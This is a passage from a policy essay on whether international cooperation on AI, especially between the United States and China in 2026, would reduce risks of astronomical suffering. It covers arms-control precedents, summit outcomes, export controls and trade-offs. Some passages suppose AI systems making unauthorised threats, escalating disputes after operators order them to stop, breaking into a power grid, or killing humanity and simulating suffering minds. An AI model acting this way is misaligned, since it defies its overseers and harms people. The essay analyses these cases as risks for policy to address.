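The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. The United States would have destroyed much of its share anyway, because Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing stock. The convention probably mattered more in Russia, which destroyed about 40,000 tonnes, partly with foreign money.

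Destroying declared stocks did not end the use of chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, then used chemical weapons again. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent used in a 2018 attack in England and the poison it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Inspectors can evidently oversee the destruction of an industrial arsenal and still miss the small quantities needed for an assassination.

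### Dafoe's conditions

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford, lists six conditions that would make cooperation over advanced AI more likely. Dafoe calls them conjectures, but the INF Treaty fits them fairly well. The treaty had a simple rule and only two parties. Inspectors could count missiles, and neither side could have won a war by hiding a few, because both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

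The table gives Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 and a rough judgement of what has changed.

| Cooperation is more likely if both sides | AI in 2018, according to Dafoe | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a lot from an agreement and little from acting alone | Possibly favourable, if they came to see the danger | Mixed |
| Trust each other | Fairly favourable | Worse |
| Agree on a simple rule | Unfavourable | Somewhat better |
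| Can check compliance easily and quickly | Unfavourable, but new techniques might help | Better for large sites |
| Lose little if the other cheats | Unfavourable, but new techniques might help | Worse |
| Have little reason to cheat | Unfavourable | Worse |

In 2018, Dafoe thought China and the West had a more cooperative relationship than rivals in other arms races, but his optimism about trust has not held up. By the time of his later overview, also called *AI Governance*, China had effectively banned most Western AI services, the United States was trying to keep China dependent on foreign chip technology, and joint research was attracting political suspicion. But trust may be the condition states need least, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed many of their treaties while they were enemies.

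The prospects for a simple rule have improved. Scharre and Lamberth say that "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas", and compare it to a nineteenth-century promise of no industrialisation. A cap on training computation would be clearer because it is a number, although the proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000. They also find that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. For example, limits on submarines and on bombing from the air both collapsed in wartime. The main exceptions are the complicated treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had only two parties and governed what each could own in peacetime. A cap on training would belong in this more promising group if few other countries could train leading models.

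It is harder to judge whether AI agreements could be verified. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. That seems too pessimistic about large data centres, which outsiders can already find. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that improved monitoring doesn't always make agreements easier to reach, because it can also make spying easier. With software, unlike missiles, a government could also show inspectors a permitted system and install a forbidden one after they left.

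The most serious change is in how much damage a cheater could do. Dafoe thought this risk would be low if breakout took a long time, if the technology favoured defence, or if AI was predictably not going to transform the world soon. Few people would now count on the last condition, and a state with a very large data centre could break out of a training cap within days. The reward for cheating may also keep growing. Dafoe's overview notes that once a country can reliably retaliate, its 300th warhead adds little, which is why China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. (It has since built many more.) Each improvement in AI, by contrast, may bring a further military or economic advantage.

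After the Tokugawa family unified Japan in 1603, its government brought gun production under central control and paid gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made any guns. Scharre and Lamberth call the resulting 250 years almost without firearms one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever. Japan could do this because it had one government and no foreign power was threatening to invade. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the country had no effective defences, and its next government rapidly built a modern army. Tomasik suggests that the best hope for avoiding arms races may be a similar global monopoly, though he doesn't expect one soon enough to make arms control unnecessary.

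The verdict on the first condition is mixed because more leaders now talk about catastrophic risks from AI, but AI has also become far more valuable, which makes acting alone more tempting. Dafoe adds that the danger of nuclear weapons is easier to understand than the danger of AI. Scharre and Lamberth point out that people didn't fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them. States would have to agree on a treaty against s-risks before any such demonstration.

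### Bans on cruel weapons

People worried about s-risks could aim for something narrower than a limit on AI development. States have long banned weapons for the kind of suffering they cause, beginning with exploding bullets in 1868 and expanding bullets in 1899. A later treaty forbids weapons that leave fragments X-rays can't detect, such as bullets that would leave glass shards in a wound. Governments banned these weapons because they caused pain that did little to help anyone win, not to preserve a balance of power.

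Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". States are most willing to give up a weapon that is horrible but not especially useful. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the clearest success. It still allows "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, so armies lost very little. The ban also defines the weapon by its purpose rather than by technical details, which can quickly become outdated or leave loopholes. For example, an 1899 declaration banned gas-filled projectiles, but Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War.

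The ban on blinding lasers probably prevented weapons that states would otherwise have built. A Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser in 1995, and the United States cancelled one of its own laser programmes that year. Still, neither country depended on such weapons, so the ban is weak evidence that states would give up weapons they considered vital.

An agreement against preparing atrocities with AI could likewise define what it bans by purpose, covering any system built to cause suffering. Most armies would give up little, because tormenting simulated minds doesn't destroy an enemy's weapons. The agreement could also build on existing bans on torture, just as the bans on chemical and biological weapons built on ancient prohibitions of poison. No government is known to have such a system, so none would have to give one up.

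This comparison works better for cruelty out of revenge or sadism than for extortion, where horror makes the threat useful. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them, partly because fear of them deters attacks. A government that came to depend on threats of mass suffering might be just as unwilling to give them up. The laser ban, which succeeded while leaving armies a milder substitute, suggests a partial remedy. Surrogate goals could likewise give extortionists something harmless to threaten.

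Another difficulty is that fear of retaliation protects only those who can retaliate or have allies who will. The Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people because, as Scharre and Lamberth put it, he had no fear of retribution. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with it. Animals and digital minds could not retaliate in this way, so they would need protection from governments that cared about them, or from a widely shared revulsion strong enough to restrain people who had nothing to fear.

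Revulsion at a weapon can weaken when a country feels threatened. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the ban on anti-personnel landmines in December 1997, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left it. Poland's withdrawal took effect last, in February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty while it is at war with Russia, although legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

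Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria, so the withdrawals don't explain most of it. The count also includes casualties from other explosives left over from wars. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed and 163 square kilometres of land cleared in 2025.

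The landmine ban therefore still has benefits, but countries left it when mines looked useful against a possible Russian invasion. Their departure fits Scharre and Lamberth's explanation and shows that a weapon's military value can change long after governments ban it. Talks on autonomous weapons, which many armies expect to be very useful, have made less progress. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

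Bans of this kind target deliberate cruelty, so they would also do little to reduce incidental s-risks. Farm animal welfare laws are a closer precedent for those risks, and most still allow painful practices that make meat cheaper.

Timing may matter most for agential s-risks. Scharre and Lamberth think states can sometimes ban a new weapon more easily than an established one, because no army depends on it yet and no officials have built careers around it. That is still true of systems designed to cause suffering, but it might not be after the first successful threat.

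## How far have governments got, and what holds them back?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable AI systems may become or how fast anyone may develop them. The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed on some "minimum guardrails" and on keeping humans involved in major military decisions. None of this is a treaty, and the two governments describe parts of it differently.

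### Summits and UN bodies

The international AI summits began in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed the closing declaration, which warned that the most advanced models could cause serious, "even catastrophic" harm. Later summits moved away from that subject. The Seoul summit in 2024 mainly produced voluntary commitments by companies. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, and Vice-President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The New Delhi summit in February 2026 dealt mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits, and produced a non-binding declaration.

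In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. Both cover only non-military uses, and neither can make rules. The United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026.

The closest thing to a binding treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights and democracy when they use AI. But the convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it would do little to limit a race between great powers. China has also not signed it.

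### Washington, September 2026

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. His account of China's position was at best incomplete, judging by the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which had Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

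Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes on every point about AI. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In substance, both lists include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents.

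According to the White House, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's list doesn't mention this agreement and keeps the term "AI". The difference is probably harmless, but if "SI" is read in the researchers' sense of "superintelligence", a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover any incident that has happened so far.

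A more serious gap is that nobody has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that at talks before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That system would cover an AI agent that broke into a power grid, but it might not cover a dangerous result in a company's own tests, which a government might want to hear about much earlier.

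The dialogue had begun a few days before the leaders announced it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held it during their eighth round of economic and trade talks. It was the first under that arrangement, but American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting did not lead to a regular series. Because the AI dialogue is attached to the trade talks, senior officials attend, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the incident channel. However, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

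China's list ends with a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI system did something alarming during a confrontation at sea, officers would probably need this military crisis channel more than the one for AI incidents.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour. That day Trump told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

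Bessent gave more detail on CNBC the next day, but he described the military understanding in two ways. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part each time a missile defence system chose a target, while the second would let a person order the operation and leave every later choice to software. Neither version sets a minimum for what the person has to do, so an officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets an hour would count as involved.

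The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency's report of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He does not say they have agreed to do so, and the report contains nothing about guardrails or military decisions. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published nearly the same sentence about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

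| | American account | Chinese account | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange by November | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange in November | One round held in September |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Announced, with no definition of an incident |
| Military crisis communication | Faster work on it | Memorandum to follow as soon as possible | Promised |
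| Guardrails | "Minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned | Known from an interview |
| Human control | Humans involved in "any" military decisions, or in "major" operations | AI should always stay under human control | Stated, with no published rules |

Nothing in the table is legally binding. The commitments in the first three rows appear in public statements by both governments, so each would lose some face by denying them. The last two rest largely on what American officials told television interviewers, so China could truthfully say that it never published such a promise.

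### What each government refuses

The American government does not want to bind its AI industry. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails. In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. At home, the administration has relied on the voluntary accord with six companies.

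The US position may be less fixed than this suggests. In eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" to accepting minimum guardrails. He and Kratsios also object mainly to *global* rules. People who would never agree to a UN agency might accept a deal between two governments that creates no new international body.

China's public position sounds more cooperative, but nobody has tested it with a concrete proposal. Most meaningful limits on AI would need some checking, and Chatham House judged that China could not currently accept outside access to its models' weights or training. China does accept inspectors in other fields, including under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, but an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them. As long as Washington refuses to negotiate limits, Beijing can call for safety cooperation without saying what it would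 let inspectors see, and American officials can cite Chinese secrecy as a reason not to negotiate.

### Export controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The best American chip China can still buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own.

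In 2025 China responded to American tariffs with export controls of its own on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the controls reduced supplies to the United States and other countries. In September the White House was still trying to return shipments to "appropriate levels", and the Shenzhen meeting did not settle the matter.

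Chip controls protect the American lead and might also give the United States something to trade. But the policy is nearly the opposite of the bargain that Stafford and Trager studied, in which the leader shares older technology and the laggard stops racing in return. A government that can't buy the older technology gains little by stopping and has a strong reason to make its own. Chips that China makes for itself also fall outside the supply chain that most verification proposals rely on. So the controls may help the United States stay ahead of China while making a verifiable agreement harder to reach.

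The timing did no obvious harm in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug, a viral moment on an escalator and the first time Xi had met a foreign leader at the airport. Either the two leaders have learned to keep trade and tech disputes separate from the rest of the relationship, or the AI talks were too modest for the controls to threaten.

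### Distrust and domestic politics

The full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem. After Shenzhen, for example, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Just before the summit, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The presidents did not discuss it, but it will not have made anyone in Washington more willing to share technical information.

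Channels between the United States and China have tended to fail when they were most needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, urging the United States to "avoid major setbacks". An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, since refusing a call is an easy and visible way to protest.

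American politics makes a formal treaty difficult regardless of what China wants. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block it. The Senate never voted on SALT II, and in 1999 it rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor can usually drop it more easily than a treaty.

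Trade also offers quicker political rewards than AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that it was easier to make progress on farm exports than on AI and chips. Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and he thought a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states. No comparable group of voters will notice if an incident channel gets good procedures. Outsiders can see much less of the political pressures on Xi.

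The present arrangements depend a lot on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Open-weight models

Even a firm agreement between the United States and China would not cover everyone who can use advanced AI, because no government can recall an open-weight model after its release. Open models follow closed ones so closely that if the two governments banned a dangerous capability when it first appeared in a closed model, they might have only about three months to stop others from releasing it in an open one.

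China would probably give up more than the United States by restricting such releases, because its open-weight models are popular abroad and bring its companies customers and influence. But American companies also release open-weight models, so the obstacle exists in both countries.

Open weights make joint testing easier, because China's reluctance to show its models to foreigners cannot apply to models it has already released. Researchers in both countries can test these models for dangerous skills, or for how they behave when they bargain and receive threats, and compare results without an inspection agreement. A joint testing programme could start with these models, but it would reveal little about those that companies or armies keep private, which are likely to be more dangerous.

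### Treaty time and AI time

The next table shows how long governments took to negotiate some well-known arms control treaties, measured from the start of formal talks to the first signatures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is measured from the first American draft instead. The last column applies the same pace to AI talks that begin in January 2027.

| Treaty | Talks | Time to signature | AI treaty at the same pace |
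|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2009–10 | 11 months | December 2027 |
| SALT I | 1969–72 | 2½ years | Mid-2029 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–68 | 3 years | Late 2029 |
| INF Treaty | 1981–87 | 6 years | Early 2033 |
| START I | 1982–91 | 9 years | Early 2036 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–93 | 13 years | Late 2039 |

Ratification took longer still. New START needed another ten months to enter into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years.

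Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts well before most of these dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that another group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. An AI treaty negotiated as quickly as New START would be ready for signature in the last weeks of 2027. But New START was quick because negotiators could reuse much of the system under which Americans and Russians had inspected each other's missiles for 15 years under START I, and no similar system exists for AI.

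The forecasts could easily be wrong, and not everyone accepts these groups' model of AI progress. Expert-level AI would not bring dominance immediately, so a treaty signed in 2029 could still prevent a good deal of harm. But it would have to deal with systems that already existed and governments that had started to depend on them.

Negotiators also need less time than the table suggests, because most of that time was spent waiting for politics to change. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in late 1983, and formal talks resumed only in 1985. After five years of deadlock, negotiators in Moscow finished the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 in ten days, once both sides agreed to leave out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A similar shortcut for AI would be to limit training only at very large data centres and accept that smaller ones are too hard to check.

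Governments can move even faster without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They signed no agreement and nobody inspected the results, so outsiders never learned exactly how much of its cuts Russia carried out. Still, the announcements took thousands of warheads out of service, partly because both leaders already wanted to be rid of them. Trump and Xi could announce matching limits on AI training just as quickly, but neither has shown any sign of wanting them.

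### Do the small steps matter?

One argument for the September and November agreements is that officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side fears. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The Cold War offers some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war they used it to explain their fleet movements, which either side could have misread.

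Small steps could also affect the race itself if it resembles a stag hunt. In the earlier example, each side does better by holding back if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will too. Contacts that raised both sides' confidence from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore change both decisions, even without directly limiting AI development. It is unclear whether talks can raise confidence that much, since a government that planned to race would also use friendly words. New chip restrictions in the same week are better evidence of Washington's intentions because they require more sacrifice than words do.

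Good evidence supports the argument that the agreements mostly disguise a continuing race, and some of it comes from Bessent. He said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he insisted that American laboratories stay ahead. A promise that leaves everyone free to race requires no one to give anything up, and it may do some harm if it persuades the public that governments have the problem under control. Nothing in the summit reports suggests that either leader offered to slow anything down.

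Both arguments can be partly right, because a channel can help in an emergency without slowing the race. The first seems stronger for preventing accidental war, and the second for everything that depends on how fast the race moves. The coming months should give better evidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the talks are serious, officials will agree on what counts as an incident and name the people who answer the phone, and the militaries will sign their memorandum. It would be even stronger evidence if the dialogue continued through the next dispute over trade or Taiwan.

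There is also some evidence that great powers can still discuss restraint while they compete. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met and announced agreements that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). But Trump and Xi have not yet agreed on a name for AI, whereas the three powers had decades of experience with nuclear weapons and understood the subject.

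### What the official texts leave out

China's September list and its account of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention suffering, the welfare of AI systems or threats between AI systems. Neither do the White House's passages on AI that The Korea Times quotes, or the remarks Trump and Bessent reportedly made afterwards. Even the Bletchley declaration, which expresses the most concern of the summit texts, is about harm to people and does not mention the possibility that AI systems might be harmed.

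This is unsurprising, since few voters or officials have heard of s-risks. The closest governments have come to addressing these risks is the principle of human control, but a leader could still order a threat under that principle, and digital minds could still suffer under complete human control.

The agreements are vague enough to allow some additions. Officials still have to define an "incident", and they could include any case in which an AI system makes a serious threat that its owner did not authorise, or keeps escalating a dispute after its operators tell it to stop. Both governments would want to know about such cases for ordinary military reasons, so neither would need to accept any views about the far future. AI welfare would be much harder to add. A government that reported possible suffering in its own systems would be admitting something its rival could not check, and would probably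 expect its companies to bear the cost.

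## Could cooperation make suffering risks worse, and how does it compare with other measures?

An agreement on AI could keep the peace and still increase suffering. Its enforcers might become oppressive, or the powers that signed it might ignore everyone who had no part in the negotiations. Most supporters of arms control can treat these as side issues because they mainly want to prevent war and extinction. People who want to prevent suffering risks can't, and they also have to ask whether their time and money would do more good elsewhere.

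### A permanent dictatorship

Totalitarian governments have so far been fairly short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China began to relax after Mao died, and that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world has been lucky.

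Advanced AI could make dictatorships last. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Stalin's and Mao's successors had different ideas from theirs, but a future dictator could leave power to an AI system with his own goals. Replacing human officials and soldiers with AI would also remove the risk that they lose faith in the regime. A foreign army could still overthrow the regime, unless it governed the whole world.

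Caplan worries about political unification. In a 2008 book chapter, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He acknowledged on Econlib (2008) that any answer involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* raises the same worry about a more unified world government, and Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that the world's problems don't require a world government.

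The best-known argument on the other side comes from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. A strong global government could stop people from using such a technology, but *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that empowering such a government would probably increase existential risk. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the investor Peter Thiel thinks that stories of existential threat from AI make it easier to establish a global tyranny.

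However, no agreement under serious discussion would create a world government. The United States and China would each have a veto under the MIRI draft, and the number of countries, on which Caplan's estimate depends, would stay the same. *Stable totalitarianism* also notes that a regime would have to succeed at several unlikely steps, including gaining control of much of the world and then entrenching itself. A race might make gaining that control easier, since a winner with a decisive advantage could rule other countries without their consent. Barnett and Scher accordingly rated bad lock-in as less likely under a halt than under an American national project.

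The objection is stronger against some methods of enforcement than others. A government that tracks large clusters of chips learns little about its citizens, whereas one that controls what researchers may teach and publish has a tool for suppressing dissent. The MIRI draft includes controls on research and has no end date. A limit on hardware that lapsed unless both governments renewed it would be less useful to an aspiring dictator, but also easier to escape.

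### Victims without a vote

Countries at peace still run factory farms. Governments might agree on how to share the profits from billions of digital workers without asking whether the workers suffer, and a lasting agreement could prolong that neglect. Peace would also leave governments with more resources that could be used to cause harm. In the earlier example of two powers disputing 100 points, a war destroys 30. If the powers used a tenth of what they had left for activities that cause suffering, they would use 7 points after a war and 10 after a settlement.

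But Baumann and DiGiovanni both point out that negotiation also gives the few who care about the victims some influence. Suppose A wants a ban on painful uses of digital minds, and the ban would leave B 1 point worse off. B gains 15 points by avoiding war, so it could accept the ban and still come out 14 points ahead. If the two powers were racing, A would have little say over what B did in its own data centres.

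Such protections would be easier to include in the original agreement than to add later. In a council that decides by consensus, a minority can block a new rule on AI welfare even if most members support it. Negotiators could at least include a duty to reconsider the question as evidence about digital minds improves. Without this duty, the victims might be no worse off than in a race, where companies have strong reasons to skip such protections, but their situation could last longer.

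### A crueller winner

Supporters of racing fear that restraint would let a worse regime win. For s-risks, the harm depends on how much worse that regime is. Suppose a future led by the present leader has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing an s-risk, and one led by its rival has a 5 per cent chance. If restraint raises the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 20 per cent, the total risk rises from 0.95 to 1.4 per cent. Restraint would have to reduce the risk by about a third, whichever side wins, to make up for this.

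This is a good argument against a long pause by one side, but a much weaker one against a limit that both sides keep, because such a limit doesn't have to change who is ahead. The argument also requires knowing which side is crueller, and each government would probably say the other is.

A smaller gap between rivals can also reduce some risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that can deploy a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. The shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so the leader might be safer without its lead. But the shared risks in the model are dangers such as accidental escalation, so the result doesn't address the fear of what a cruel government would do with a system that works.

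### Inspections and extortion

A threat works better if the target can see that it is real. In the earlier extortion example, the threatener gained 50 points if the target yielded and lost 5 if it had to carry out the threat. If the target yields only one time in 20, the threatener loses 2.25 points on average and does better not to make the threat. But if inspectors could read the threatener's software and confirm that it would carry out the threat automatically, the target might yield six times in ten. The threatener would then gain 28 points on average, so it would make the threat, and four times in ten the target would refuse and the suffering would happen.

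The target could use the same openness to prove that its own system never gives in, which would make threats pointless. But if both sides commit before seeing what the other has done, they are back in a commitment race.

Clifton suggests learning from the law, which helps people make some commitments but not others. Courts enforce contracts, which has made trade much easier, but the law typically doesn't let a blackmailer arrange to be locked up if he fails to carry out his threat. An AI treaty could similarly help each side prove that it will keep its promises, while banning devices meant to make threats believable. Inspectors who count chips or rerun part of a training run would do little to make threats believable, because they learn how much computing power a state has and very little about what its systems will do when a rival refuses a demand.

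### Talk of a race

When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed rapidly improving AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent it, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Tomasik quotes this in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, after a friend had warned him that publicising the idea of an AI arms race could make governments start one.

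He had several reasons for thinking there was little danger in talking about AI races. Films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, and governments can't develop ways to verify an agreement if they don't know what it is for. Governments that think about the problem decades ahead have time to try negotiating before they fall far behind. And if talking about races did turn out to be harmful, people could promote international cooperation for its other benefits without mentioning AI.

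Tomasik was thinking of people who mention a race to prevent it, but much of the later talk came from people who wanted to win. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) examined the risks of this rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* warned that talk of AI as an all-powerful machine, even from people who fear it, encourages nations to compete for control of it.

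Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article also reports that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

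Transformer also reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Public plans can't rule out a secret project, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies do talk about AGI. Still, China's stated plans differ enough from the American account of them to suggest that the account goes beyond the evidence. In a stag hunt, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to end cooperation.

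Staying silent about the AI race would achieve little now, since both governments have heard about it many times. The wording still matters, because "we must win" and "we could both lose" encourage different responses. More caution may be sensible when discussing s-risks, because a detailed account of how to extort a government by threatening digital minds could give someone a new idea.

### If more futures survive

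Preventing extinction also preserves futures in which s-risks could occur. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 30 per cent and that an s-risk occurs in 1 per cent of the futures in which humanity survives. The overall probability of an s-risk is then 0.7 × 1 per cent, or 0.7 per cent. If cooperation lowers the risk of extinction to 20 per cent and changes nothing else, that probability rises to 0.8 per cent.

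Cooperation lowers the total only if it also makes the surviving futures better. The total stays the same if the risk in those futures falls from 1 per cent to 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 per cent, so cooperation would have to cut it by more than an eighth. If half the s-risk in surviving futures came from conflict between powers, cooperation would have to prevent slightly more than a quarter of those conflicts. That is demanding, but not absurd for a policy aimed at preventing conflict.

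The calculation so far has assumed that suffering ends with extinction. This is roughly right for a pandemic that kills everyone, though wild animals would go on suffering. But a misaligned AI that killed everyone would still exist, and it might settle space and simulate beings that suffer. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues more generally that the value of preventing extinction depends on how extinction would happen. The next table assumes that misaligned AI causes every extinction and varies the share of those futures that contain an s-risk.

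| Share of AI-caused extinctions with an s-risk | Total s-risk without cooperation | Total with cooperation, if surviving futures are no better | Cooperation lowers the total if the 1% becomes less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70% | 0.80% | 0.875% |
| 0.5% | 0.85% | 0.90% | 0.94% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 1.30% | 1.20% | 1.125% |

If misaligned AI is more likely than surviving humans to cause an s-risk, preventing extinction alone reduces the total risk. In the last row, cooperation would help even if it made surviving futures slightly worse. In a mixed case, AI might cause half the extinctions that cooperation prevents, with a 2 per cent chance of an s-risk, and pandemics the other half, with no chance of one. The two effects would then cancel out.

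Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. An AI indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for a small gain in efficiency, while some humans would object. But humans hold grudges, and many value creating new life, which an indifferent AI would not. A rival can also extort an AI that shares human values by threatening to cause suffering, but has no reason to threaten one that doesn't care. The table counts s-risks without regard to their size, although one could be millions of times worse than another.

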